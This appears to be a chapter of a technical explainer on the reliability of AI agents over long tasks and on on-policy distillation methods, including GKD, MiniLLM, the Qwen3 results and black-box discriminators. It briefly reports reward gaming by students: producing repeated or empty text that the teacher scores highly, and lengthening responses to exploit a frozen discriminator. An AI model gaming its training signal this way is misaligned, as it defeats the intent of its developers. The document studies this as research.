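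Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR-style curves can't rule out a hazard that rises within each task, however precise the data are.

Running the same task repeatedly helps test whether the hazard is constant within each task. If it is, the chance that two runs both succeed should equal the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. In the example, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 41% of the time, the same as the success rate for one run of a two-hour task. If the hazard falls during a task, the single-run task with the matching success rate is more than twice as long, and if the hazard rises, it is less than twice as long.

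Zhao applied this test to METR's public data and found no evidence of a declining hazard for any model. In the older of two data releases, the results pointed to a rising hazard for all five frontier models. The results from the newer release were less clear. Three of the five frontier models that allowed a comparison between runs started at different times showed a rise, but none of the ten did when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

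We would expect compounding errors to produce a rising hazard. But the test assumes that a long task is like a short one that continues for longer, and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. If difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time a human needs, Zhao's method shows a rising hazard even without compounding. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to run agents on the same task at several lengths.

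Zhao also cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian (2026) that is harder to reconcile with random slips. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated runs on a METR task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Random slips therefore seem to explain less of an agent's success rate than LeCun's formula would suggest, and much of it seems to depend on which tasks the agent can do.

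### Where METR's measure stands now

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March then lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has few tasks that the newest models can't do.

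The 16 hours are the time a human expert would need, not the time the agent works, and the agent fails about half of its attempts at tasks of that length. Its 80% horizon would be about 5 hours with a constant hazard and about 2.4 hours with a Weibull curve and $k = 0.6$.

The tasks also come from software engineering and research, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) warns that abilities vary greatly between types of work. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code for working 3D scenes, GPT-6 Astra scored roughly a fifth as high on 13-step tasks as on short ones. The drop was smaller when it worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, so the software around a model also affects how well it handles long tasks.

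METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. That ability may not come from imitation, because developers also train frontier agents with reinforcement learning on the agents' own attempts. METR's results therefore don't show that cloning alone could produce an agent with a 16-hour horizon.

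## How on-policy distillation works

On-policy distillation, like DAgger, trains the student in the states that its own actions lead to. In its most common form, though, the teacher only scores the tokens the student generated and never supplies a better action.

### One update

Suppose the coding student is learning to fix the crash on empty date fields. One round of training has four steps:

1. The student attempts the task, sampling each token from its own probabilities.
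2. The teacher processes the student's rollout. At each of the student's tokens, it computes the probabilities it would have assigned itself, given the student's text so far.
3. The training program measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's at each token.
4. The program changes the student's parameters slightly to reduce that distance, and the updated student makes new attempts.

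As Thinking Machines point out, the smaller student model does all the writing, and the teacher only scores the result. This saves compute because a language model needs a separate pass through its network for each token it writes, but can compute the probabilities for an existing text in a single pass. Training can also use unfinished rollouts, because the scores don't depend on whether the attempt succeeds.

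### Two ways to measure the distance

Suppose the student has edited the wrong function, the tests have failed, and the student is about to write its next command. To simplify the arithmetic, assume the vocabulary has only three tokens, "open", "undo" and "edit", each of which begins a different command. The teacher would probably open another file or undo the edit, but the student often edits the same function again.

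The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two sets of probabilities. *Forward KL* averages over the teacher's choices, and *reverse KL* averages over the student's:

$$D_{\text{forward}} = \sum_v p_T(v)\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)} \qquad\qquad D_{\text{reverse}} = \sum_v p_S(v)\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

Here $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the result is in *nats*.

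| Next token | Teacher | Student | Contribution to forward KL | Contribution to reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "open" | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.11 | −0.09 |
| "undo" | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.53 | −0.14 |
| "edit" | 0.01 | 0.40 | −0.04 | 1.48 |
| Total | | | 0.60 | 1.25 |

Most of the forward KL comes from "undo", which the teacher uses often and the student underuses. The reverse KL comes entirely from "edit", which the student overuses and the teacher almost never uses.

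The two divergences also change the student differently. A model computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each token and then converts the logits into probabilities. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) derives how each divergence changes with the logit $z_v$ of a token:

$$\frac{\partial D_{\text{forward}}}{\partial z_v} = p_S(v) - p_T(v) \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial D_{\text{reverse}}}{\partial z_v} = p_S(v)\left[\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)} - D_{\text{reverse}}\right]$$

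Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to its gradient. In the example, before multiplying by the learning rate, forward KL pushes "undo" up by 0.29 and "open" up by 0.10, and pushes "edit" down by 0.39. Reverse KL pushes "edit" down by 0.98, "open" up by 0.72, and "undo" up by only 0.26, although the student underrates "undo" most.

If the student can match the teacher exactly, forward and reverse KL are both zero at the same point, and the choice between them only affects how training gets there. The choice matters more when the student is too small to match the teacher. *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with several peaks. Under forward KL, the curve has to cover all the peaks, so it also covers the gaps between them. Under reverse KL, it fits one major peak and leaves out the rest. In text, a gap is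 something the teacher would hardly ever write, such as a command that combines parts of two incompatible plans.

### Generalized Knowledge Distillation

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, treated distillation explicitly as imitation learning with an expert who can answer questions. Their method, Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD), has two settings. One is the fraction $\lambda$ of training text that the student writes itself, and the other is the divergence $D$. GKD minimizes

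$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{data}}\big[D(p_T\,\|\,p_S)(y\mid x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_S(\cdot\mid x)}\big[D(p_T\,\|\,p_S)(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response, and $D(p_T\,\|\,p_S)(y\mid x)$ is the average divergence over the tokens of $y$. With $\lambda = 0$ and forward KL, this is word-level distillation on a fixed set of texts. With $\lambda = 1$, the student writes every response.

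In the second term, GKD treats the sampled responses as fixed during each update, even though changing the student's parameters also changes which responses it will write. Agarwal and colleagues say that this makes training stable and efficient. DAgger also treats the states it has collected as fixed.

Besides forward and reverse KL, they tried a compromise called the generalized Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares both models with a mixture $M = \beta p_T + (1-\beta)p_S$:

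$$D_{\text{JSD}(\beta)} = \beta\, D_{KL}(p_T\,\|\,M) + (1-\beta)\, D_{KL}(p_S\,\|\,M)$$

The gradient of the generalized Jensen–Shannon divergence behaves like that of forward KL when $\beta$ is near 0 and like that of reverse KL when $\beta$ is near 1. The divergence is also bounded, so one very improbable token can't dominate an update. With $\beta = 0.5$, it is 0.17 in the three-token example and can never exceed 0.69.

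The experiments used Google's T5 models, with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 to 800 million. All the students had already had supervised fine-tuning, because the teacher can give useful feedback only on responses of reasonable quality. Averaged over student sizes, on-policy GKD improved the students 2.1 times as much as the usual distillation methods did on summarizing news articles, 1.7 times as much on English-to-German translation, and 1.9 times as much on grade-school math.

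The math experiments varied $\lambda$, the share of training responses written by the student. Training only on the student's responses gave better results than training on a fixed dataset or a mixture of the two, and accuracy generally rose with $\lambda$ above 25%. For summarization, on-policy training on 5% of the articles, without any reference summaries, did better than two older methods trained on the whole dataset.

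No divergence was best on every task. Forward KL worked well in math, versions of Jensen–Shannon divergence did better in translation, and reverse KL clearly did best for training the student to follow general instructions. Moving from forward toward reverse KL made summaries less varied but often better when the student sampled at the normal temperature.

These are older results. The math teacher solved only 27.9% of its test problems, and each task required a single response rather than many turns with an environment.

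### MiniLLM and the consequences of a token

Gu and colleagues worked on the same problem at the same time, but they minimized the reverse KL between whole responses. The first token of a response then matters in two ways: the teacher may consider it unlikely, and it may lead the student into a passage that the teacher considers unlikely. Their update therefore multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by a return that includes all later tokens (up to a constant):

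$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T}\log\frac{p_T(y_{t'}\mid y_{<t'},x)}{p_S(y_{t'}\mid y_{<t'},x)}$$

If the coding student writes "edit" and its next fifty tokens are also ones the teacher would avoid, MiniLLM counts the penalties for all of those tokens against "edit". GKD counts only the penalty for "edit". MiniLLM's objective is closer to what we want in a long task, where the harm from a mistake often comes later.

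It is also much harder to optimize. A sum over hundreds of tokens is noisy and tends to favor short responses, so much that students learned to write nothing. Small students also produced degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, that the teacher scored highly.

Gu and colleagues added three corrections. They computed the immediate part of each return exactly instead of estimating it from one sample, and they divided the later part by the number of remaining tokens. They also drew each token from a mixture with a 20% weight on the teacher's probabilities, much as DAgger lets the expert choose some of the actions.

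With all the corrections, a GPT-2 student with 125 million parameters scored 27.4 on a measure of overlap with reference answers. Removing the length correction lowered the score to 17.4, and removing the teacher's influence on sampling lowered it to 22.3. Computing the immediate part exactly mostly made training steadier, and removing it lowered the score only to 27.0.

Gu and colleagues also measured compounding errors directly in the same student, as the excess error that comes from continuing the student's own text instead of a correct prefix. This error kept growing with response length in students trained by ordinary distillation, but with MiniLLM it was much lower and stopped accumulating after about 150 tokens. The test used one small model writing short answers, so we can't infer from it what happens over 8,000 tokens of tool use.

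### A reward for each token

Thinking Machines use a simpler version of reverse KL. For each token $y_t$ that the student writes, the reward is

$$r_t = \log p_T(y_t\mid y_{<t},x) - \log p_S(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

In the three-token example, the reward is 0.18 for "open", 1.36 for "undo" and −3.69 for "edit". The average, weighted by how often the student writes each token, is −1.25, which is the negative of the reverse KL divergence. Raising the average reward therefore lowers the divergence.

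As in standard reinforcement learning, the training program then raises the probability of tokens with positive rewards and lowers that of tokens with negative ones. Thinking Machines describes its implementation as a one-line change to reinforcement-learning software that already penalizes drift from a reference model. The change replaces the reference model with the teacher.

Each token's reward affects only that token, as in GKD. Thinking Machines acknowledge that counting later rewards too would be more mathematically correct, but found it didn't improve performance.

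A single token gives only a rough estimate of the update. If the student writes "open", the update slightly raises the probability of "open" and contains no information about "edit", whereas if it writes "edit", the update is large. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) gives a short proof that the estimate is still right on average. The reward multiplied by the gradient of the token's log-probability averages to minus the gradient of the reverse KL, so following it lowers the divergence.

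*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this sampled version the most common and lists two alternatives. At each position, the program can compare the teacher's and student's probabilities for the whole vocabulary or for a short list of likely tokens. The full comparison is precise but takes a lot of memory. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, an 8,000-token rollout requires 1.2 billion probabilities from each model. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), where a model acts as its own teacher, using the full vocabulary instead of sampled tokens raised two benchmark scores by 2.0 and 2.7 points.

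Thinking Machines also call reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means that the teacher considers the student's behavior likely, but likely behavior can still be bad. In Gu and colleagues' tests without the corrections, the reverse KL fell while the student learned to write repeated, short or meaningless strings to which the teacher gave high probability. Repetition can score well because a phrase that has already appeared many times is likely to appear again.

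### A token the student almost never writes

The student can't learn an action from the sampled reward unless it tries that action. Suppose the student gives "undo" a probability of 0.0001, "open" 0.5999 and "edit" 0.40, while the teacher's probabilities stay the same. Writing "undo" would earn a reward of 8.3, but the student writes it only once in 10,000 visits to this state. On the other visits, the training program receives no score for "undo".

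Penalizing "edit" frees some probability for other tokens. The student's existing probabilities determine where it goes, so nearly all of it goes to "open".

Calculating the reverse KL exactly hardly helps, because its gradient contains the factor $p_S(v)$. The push on "undo" is about 0.001, compared with 0.39 under forward KL. With unlimited training, the student would eventually learn the token, but a real run is likely to end first. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) notes that rescaling the rewards doesn't solve this, since a larger reward has no effect on a token that never appears.

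Forward KL avoids the problem only if the program reads the teacher's probabilities for tokens the student didn't choose. If the program estimated forward KL from the student's samples, it would have to weight each rare "undo" by 0.39/0.0001, or 3,900, to make up for its rarity, and a single sample could overwhelm an update. *D²-OPD* (2026) therefore sums over the teacher's most likely tokens at each prefix.

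An experiment in *ErrOPD* (2026) shows how large the difference between forward and reverse KL can be. The teacher wrote a particular ten-token false ID in 18.5% of its samples, and the student never wrote it. Before training, the student gave the first token that distinguishes the false ID from a real one a log-probability of −26.2, or a probability of about 4 in a trillion. After 42 training steps, forward KL had raised the log-probability by 22.4 nats, which brought the probability to about 2%, while reverse KL had lowered the log-probability by 1.3 nats.

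In this case, reverse KL protected the student from a bad habit. With a useful habit, the same property would be a handicap.

Neither student wrote the complete false ID in 2,400 samples. Forward KL had taught the token where the false ID diverges, but the student could train on the later tokens only in rollouts where it had already written that one. Similarly, forward KL can teach a coding student that never runs the tests to start the test command, but the student can't learn to interpret the results until they appear in its own rollouts.

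Developers usually fine-tune the student on the teacher's text before starting on-policy distillation. Thinking Machines explains that this fine-tuning lets the student produce new tokens, and that training with reverse KL can then select among the behaviors the student already has. Both GKD and MiniLLM start from fine-tuned students.

### States, labels and weights

Li and colleagues show that cloning, DAgger, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation share one form of update:

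$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_s,\;a\sim p_a(\cdot\mid s)}\big[\,w(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\big]$$

The methods differ in where the states $s$ come from, where the labels $a$ come from and what weight $w$ each label has. A label here is the token or action whose probability the update changes. A positive weight raises the probability and a negative weight lowers it.

| Method | Who chooses the states | Who chooses the labels | Weight |
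|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | Teacher | Teacher | 1 |
| DAgger | Teacher and student, with the student's share growing | Teacher | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | Student | Student | How much better or worse the attempt scored than expected |
| On-policy distillation with sampled tokens | Student | Student | $\log p_T - \log p_S$ |
| On-policy distillation with forward KL | Student | Every token in the vocabulary counts as a label | $p_T$ |

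The row for sampled tokens matches reinforcement learning, except that the weight comes from the teacher's probabilities instead of the outcome.

DAgger and sampled distillation can train the student on the same states but give it different information. When the coding student edits the wrong function again, DAgger trains it to write the command the teacher would give at that point. If the teacher would undo the edit, the student sees the whole undo command, even if it would never have produced that command itself. Sampled distillation instead scores the student's own command, including a reward of −3.69 for "edit". The student learns that editing again was a poor choice, but it doesn't see what the teacher would have done instead.

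Using forward KL makes distillation much more like DAgger. On average, the update is the same as if the student were trained to predict one token sampled from the teacher at each of the student's prefixes.

DAgger and on-policy distillation still differ within each turn. In the version of DAgger that Li and colleagues use, the teacher writes a whole command, so each token of the label follows the teacher's earlier tokens. In distillation, the teacher instead predicts each token given what the student has written so far. If the student has already typed the wrong file name, the teacher predicts how to finish a command on the wrong file.

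The methods also differ in what access to the teacher they need. DAgger needs only text from the teacher, so it works with a black-box teacher. Sampled distillation needs the teacher's probability for each token the student wrote, and forward KL also needs its probabilities for other tokens.

*Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, notes another difference between cloning and on-policy distillation. Developers often clone only the teacher's correct solutions, whereas on-policy distillation also passes on the teacher's mistakes. Comparing the two methods may therefore change the quality of the supervision as well as the states the student trains on.

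### The wrong answer that goes unpenalized

Thinking Machines give a real example of a student's mistake and the teacher's scores. A question from the SimpleBench set asks about ice cubes in a frying pan, and the correct answer is zero because the ice melts. The student, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, treated the question as plain arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, answers it correctly.

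The largest penalties fell on tokens that began phrases that led the student into mistakes. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it followed predictably from the reasoning before it. For instance, if the student gave that answer a probability of 97% given that reasoning and the teacher gave it 95%, the reward would be −0.02.

This is partly desirable. The mistake happened earlier, and a student that learns to avoid it will no longer reach the wrong answer by that route. Basic reinforcement learning would have penalized every token equally, including the sensible ones.

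A good score late in a rollout means only that the teacher would have continued in about the same way. In a long task, the student will make some mistakes however well it is trained, so it has to learn to recover from them. Matching the teacher after an error teaches recovery only if the teacher would recover from that state. DAgger has the same limitation, which appears in its guarantee as the recoverability term $u$.

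Teachers often fail to recover from a student's mistakes. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) took 85 wrong student solutions to problems that the teacher could usually solve, cut them off at various points and had the teacher continue. As the student's part grew longer, the share of correct continuations fell from 82% to 29%, and the share that ended with the student's own wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. Even a student that matched the teacher perfectly would therefore recover from the longest partial solutions only 29% of the time.

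*SCOPE* (2026) reports a similar decline for a 1.5-billion-parameter student on harder math problems. When the teacher took over after the student had written 80% of a wrong solution, it recovered in only about 35% of cases even in the most favorable group.

A student may not learn to recover from errors even if its teacher sometimes does. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) describes the teacher's probabilities after a wrong prefix as a mixture of continuing the error and turning back. Suppose the teacher continues the error 60% of the time and turns back 40% of the time, while the student continues it 99% of the time. Forward KL pushes up the logit of the token that turns back with a gradient of 0.39. Reverse KL pushes it up with a gradient of only 0.04, because the student so rarely writes that token.

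*Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) reports a case in which this kind of supervision seems to have done harm. The researchers trained an already capable student only on problems it was failing, without first fine-tuning it on correct solutions. During training, the student's divergence from the teacher fell, but so did its accuracy on new problems. The researchers suggest that the teacher's probabilities on wrong prefixes reinforced the student's errors. Training only on failures makes this problem unusually severe, but the result shows that a student can get worse even as its agreement with the teacher improves.

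One approach is to discard the least reliable scores. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the full response when the student's answer is correct and only an early part when the answer is wrong. This removes unreliable scores for the later states but doesn't replace them with better ones.

The teacher may be able to identify errors that its next-token probabilities don't reflect. In the test with 85 wrong solutions, the researchers also prompted the teacher to list the errors in each prefix, without showing it the correct answer. The errors it listed were about as likely to be real in long prefixes as in short ones, even though its own continuations from the long prefixes usually failed.

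These tests all used problems that a model answers in a single response. A coding agent also receives test results and error messages, which could give the teacher a reason to backtrack that a math solution would not.

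## What on-policy distillation gains, costs and requires

On-policy distillation has raised a small model's scores more than reinforcement learning did on math and coding problems answered in a single response, using about a tenth of the GPU time. The best-known figures date from 2025, and newer models have since surpassed them, but the figures are still useful for comparing methods.

### The Qwen3 comparison

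Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the company trained the smaller Qwen3 models. Each of these students first trained on responses from larger models. It then generated its own responses, and training moved its probabilities toward those of a teacher with 32 or 235 billion parameters.

To measure what the second phase contributed, Alibaba's researchers took an 8-billion-parameter student at the end of the first phase and made two copies. They trained one further with reinforcement learning and the other with on-policy distillation, using only math and coding problems. In the table, AIME is an American high-school math competition with 30 problems a year, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

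| Training | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation only | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

The distilled copy also did better on the three other benchmarks in the comparison. The 32-billion-parameter model scores 81.4% on AIME'24. If that model was the teacher, the distilled copy closed about three quarters of the gap on that benchmark.

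The GPU hours don't include those used to train the teacher. Both possible teachers had been trained with reinforcement learning, so the student was copying the results of a search that Alibaba had already run. A developer without a teacher can't save GPU hours this way.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* also claims that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve, while reinforcement learning did not. The evidence is the share of problems that the student solved at least once in 64 attempts. This share rose from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME'24 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME'25 after distillation, but did not change after reinforcement learning. Each year's AIME set has 30 problems, so each rise represents only one more problem solved, which is too little to establish the claim.

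### Nine-fold or thirty-fold

Thinking Machines tried to reproduce the result on its own training service. It fine-tuned the pretrained version of Qwen3-8B on 400,000 prompts with answers from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and the student reached 60% on AIME'24. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps, using about 77,000 prompts with four attempts at each.

The company estimates that this took 9 to 30 times less compute than reaching 70% by further fine-tuning would have, but it didn't run the further fine-tuning. Scores had been rising in proportion to the logarithm of the number of prompts, and the researchers extrapolated that trend to reach 70% at about 2 million prompts. The table gives their estimates in FLOP (floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps).

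| Stage | AIME'24 afterwards | Teacher FLOP | Student FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts | 60% | $8.5\times10^{20}$ | $3.8\times10^{20}$ |
| Further fine-tuning, to 2 million prompts (extrapolated) | About 70% | $3.4\times10^{21}$ | $1.5\times10^{21}$ |
| On-policy distillation instead | 70% | $8.4\times10^{19}$ | $8.2\times10^{19}$ |

The second row is four times the first, so it apparently counts only the 1.6 million additional prompts.

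The nine-fold figure applies when the developer already has the teacher's answers, as in this experiment, which used a public dataset. It is the ratio of the $1.5\times10^{21}$ FLOP of further student training to the $1.66\times10^{20}$ FLOP that the teacher and student together use in on-policy distillation. For a new task with no dataset, the teacher would also have to write the answers. Adding the $3.4\times10^{21}$ FLOP for this to the student's further training gives the thirty-fold figure. Thinking Machines also estimate an 18-fold saving in GPU hours, because GPUs can score many tokens in parallel. We get the same number if we leave the teacher's scoring out of the calculation.

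All of these ratios depend on the extrapolated line. The nine-fold saving would be 3.4-fold if 1 million prompts had been enough, and about 21-fold if the student had needed 4 million. Fine-tuning alone can take a model of this size past 70%. DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen3-8B scores 86%, though DeepSeek hasn't said how many prompts it used.

The ratios also leave out the first 400,000 prompts, which both routes need. Including them reduces the saving to about 3.4-fold with an existing dataset and 4.4-fold without one. That is still substantial, but a developer starting from a pretrained model should expect a saving closer to these figures than to thirty-fold.

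The researchers did not run reinforcement learning themselves. They estimated its compute from Alibaba's GPU hours, which they judged similar to the compute needed for fine-tuning on 2 million prompts. The teacher in the experiment was Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter model whose FLOPs they counted, so the stated compute for distillation is too high. Because the teacher and student had the same architecture, the experiment is weak evidence about whether a small model can copy a much larger one.

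### Where the saving comes from

In a second test, Thinking Machines did run reinforcement learning. They again started with the pretrained Qwen3-8B, trained it on math problems for 70 steps, and used the result as a teacher for a fresh copy of the pretrained model. The copy reached the teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 steps. It could also train on shorter texts and smaller batches, so the researchers estimated that distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute in total.

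This comparison separates the compute needed to find a strategy from the compute needed to copy it. Someone who has to do both saves nothing, because distilling the finished model adds 1% or 2% to the compute used for reinforcement learning. Distillation is worthwhile when one teacher trains many students, or when somebody else has already made the teacher.

An on-policy distillation update takes no less compute than a reinforcement learning update. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) counts two forward passes and one backward pass per update for both, and the distillation passes take slightly more compute because the teacher is larger than the student. Scoring takes little of the time, though. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), an ordinary distillation step took 868 seconds on two GPUs. A variant that used three frozen models instead of one teacher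 took 1,043 seconds, only 20% more, because generating the student's responses took most of the time. A tenfold saving therefore has to come mainly from fewer steps or shorter responses.

No independent team seems to have repeated Alibaba's full comparison, which started both methods from the same checkpoint and counted the hours. Alibaba used the two-phase recipe again for models that process images (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025), which suggests that the company found it worthwhile. In the independent grade-school math experiment by Sriraman and colleagues, the on-policy methods also did better on quality, though not on running time. The claim that on-policy distillation gives better results than cloning on short problems has more support than any particular figure for the saving.

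On-policy distillation can also restore skills that other training has damaged. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on internal company documents and chat data. The model's score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. The company then distilled from the original Qwen3-8B, which brought the instruction-following score back to 83% and raised the document score to 41%. The teacher was an earlier copy of the student, so this didn't require a stronger model.

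### What the method needs

The student has to be good enough to produce attempts worth scoring. For this reason, Alibaba and Thinking Machines both began with extensive off-policy training. Thinking Machines also needed much larger batches when the teacher did things the student was unlikely to do. Over many turns, a weak student has more chances to reach states where the teacher's scores are of little use.

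The number of prompts matters less. In one test, Thinking Machines trained a student on a single calculus problem, with 256 attempts in each of 20 steps, and the student approximately matched its teacher's AIME score. Reinforcement learning on one problem often just teaches the student to memorize the answer.

On-policy distillation also requires the teacher to be available throughout training, because it has to process every new attempt by the student. For behavior cloning, the teacher can generate its rollouts once, and any number of students can train on them afterwards. In the step from 60% to 70%, the 32-billion-parameter teacher used $8.4\times10^{19}$ FLOP. A model uses about 2 FLOP per parameter to process a token, so the teacher processed about 1.3 billion tokens, or 4,300 per attempt.

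The standard method also needs the teacher's probabilities and a vocabulary that teacher and student share. Developers can get a shared vocabulary by staying within one model family, as *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) does by pairing a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher with Qwen3 students of 1.7 and 4 billion. They can get the probabilities by using an open-weight teacher, whose parameters anyone can download, and running it on their own computers.

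On-policy distillation for agents requires a working environment, which math problems don't need. Recorded rollouts already contain the environment's replies, so a developer can train a student to imitate them without running any commands. A student producing its own rollouts needs a working copy of each project, with its files and tests, and has to wait for real replies. If the 308,000 attempts in the math experiment had been 80-turn coding rollouts, the environments would have had to execute almost 25 million commands. The figures above for resource use don't include this work, so they may greatly understate what the method requires for agents.

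### When the teacher provides only text

*SODA* (2026) notes that commercial models such as GPT-5 and Claude are black-box teachers. According to *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a substitute for the teacher's probabilities must extract guidance from the teacher's text and evaluate the current student's responses. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text only extracts guidance.

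Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, replace the probabilities with a second model, a *discriminator*, which learns to tell the teacher's responses from the student's. For each prompt it gives one score $D$ to the teacher's stored response $y_T$ and another to the student's new response $y_S$. Its training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(D(y_T) - D(y_S)\big)$$

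where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the teacher's response scores 2 points higher, the discriminator is 88% confident that it has identified the teacher, and the loss is 0.13. The student trains by reinforcement learning with $D(y_S)$ as its reward, so it learns to write responses that the discriminator takes for the teacher's. The discriminator keeps training too, and looks for whatever differences remain.

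The experiments used 200,000 chat prompts, with GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and GPT-4o as the grader. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student scored 50.0 before distillation, 50.6 after ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text and 52.1 after distillation with the discriminator. The discriminator method beat fine-tuning for all five students, and human raters also usually preferred its responses.

Ye and colleagues describe the 14-billion-parameter student as comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, which scored 51.7. But the student started within two points of that score, so this test barely distinguishes a strong model from a much weaker one. The result therefore doesn't show that the student acquired GPT-5-Chat's abilities in general.

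The discriminator gives one score for a whole response, so the student loses the token-by-token feedback that made on-policy distillation efficient. The score also measures resemblance to the teacher rather than correctness. When Ye and colleagues stopped updating the discriminator, the student learned within about 300 steps to exploit it by writing very long responses. Continued updates prevented this, but training was still sensitive to the setup. A 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0 when the discriminator had no preliminary training, slightly below the 49.2 from ordinary fine-tuning.

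For long tasks, a bigger drawback is that the teacher is never run on the student's attempts. As in behavior cloning, its stored answers don't show how to correct the student's own mistakes. The discriminator may give the whole attempt a lower score, but it has no example of a correction to compare the attempt with.

Another approach is to send the student's attempts to the teacher and ask for a written judgment. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) notes that these repeated queries are expensive, whereas the discriminator method can reuse one stored set of answers. A black-box teacher can also write the next command, as in DAgger. This keeps the advice specific to the student's state, but the teacher has to write far more text.

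### Rules based on training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so subjects it to additional obligations, if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. Distillation adds very little to that total. The usual estimate for pretraining is 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives 36 trillion tokens, so for a model with 8 billion parameters we get

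$$6 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times (3.6\times10^{13}) \approx 1.7\times10^{24}$$

The table compares this with the stages in the Thinking Machines experiment, counting the teacher's work as well as the student's.

| Stage | FLOP | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the student | $1.7\times10^{24}$ | 17% |
| Fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts | $1.2\times10^{21}$ | 0.012% |
| On-policy distillation | $1.7\times10^{20}$ | 0.0017% |

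On-policy distillation used about a ten-thousandth as much compute as pretraining. The developer could repeat it almost 50,000 times before the total reached the threshold. Long agent rollouts would use more compute, but even a stage that used a thousand times as much would add only about a tenth of the pretraining compute.

A threshold on a model's own training compute is therefore a poor indicator of what the model learned from a teacher. A student could acquire some of the abilities of a teacher far above the threshold while staying well below it. The Qwen3 models show that this copying takes little compute, but they aren't an example of a student learning from a teacher above the threshold, because by the same estimate the pretraining of both teachers also falls below $10^{25}$ FLOP. The EU can designate a model on other grounds, but regulators would first have to know what the model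 can do.

Pretraining the student is still expensive, but a developer can avoid that cost by downloading an open-weight model. The hardest input to replace is then a teacher with the desired ability. Compute could become a constraint again if distilling the ability to do long tasks takes vastly more attempts than distilling math ability.

### Restricting access to the teacher

If access to the teacher is the scarce input, the teacher's developer can try to restrict that access. Withholding token probabilities rules out the standard form of on-policy distillation. LawAI, a legal research group, finds no evidence that companies copying closed models have obtained token probabilities, complete hidden reasoning or internal records of agent runs. If they haven't, their approach is closer to behavior cloning or the black-box methods.

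The NSA, CISA and FBI nevertheless allege extensive copying. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accuses six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. The agencies list extracting models' reasoning among the companies' tactics, which fits poorly with LawAI's finding, and claim that distillation shortened the companies' development times and reduced their costs. China has publicly rejected such accusations, as Tom's Hardware reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

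The case for technical countermeasures rests on safety as well as commercial interests. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, warns that a malicious developer could copy a model's core abilities without its safeguards. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that companies have invested heavily in preventing the theft of model weights, but a competitor who learns from a model's outputs doesn't need the weights.

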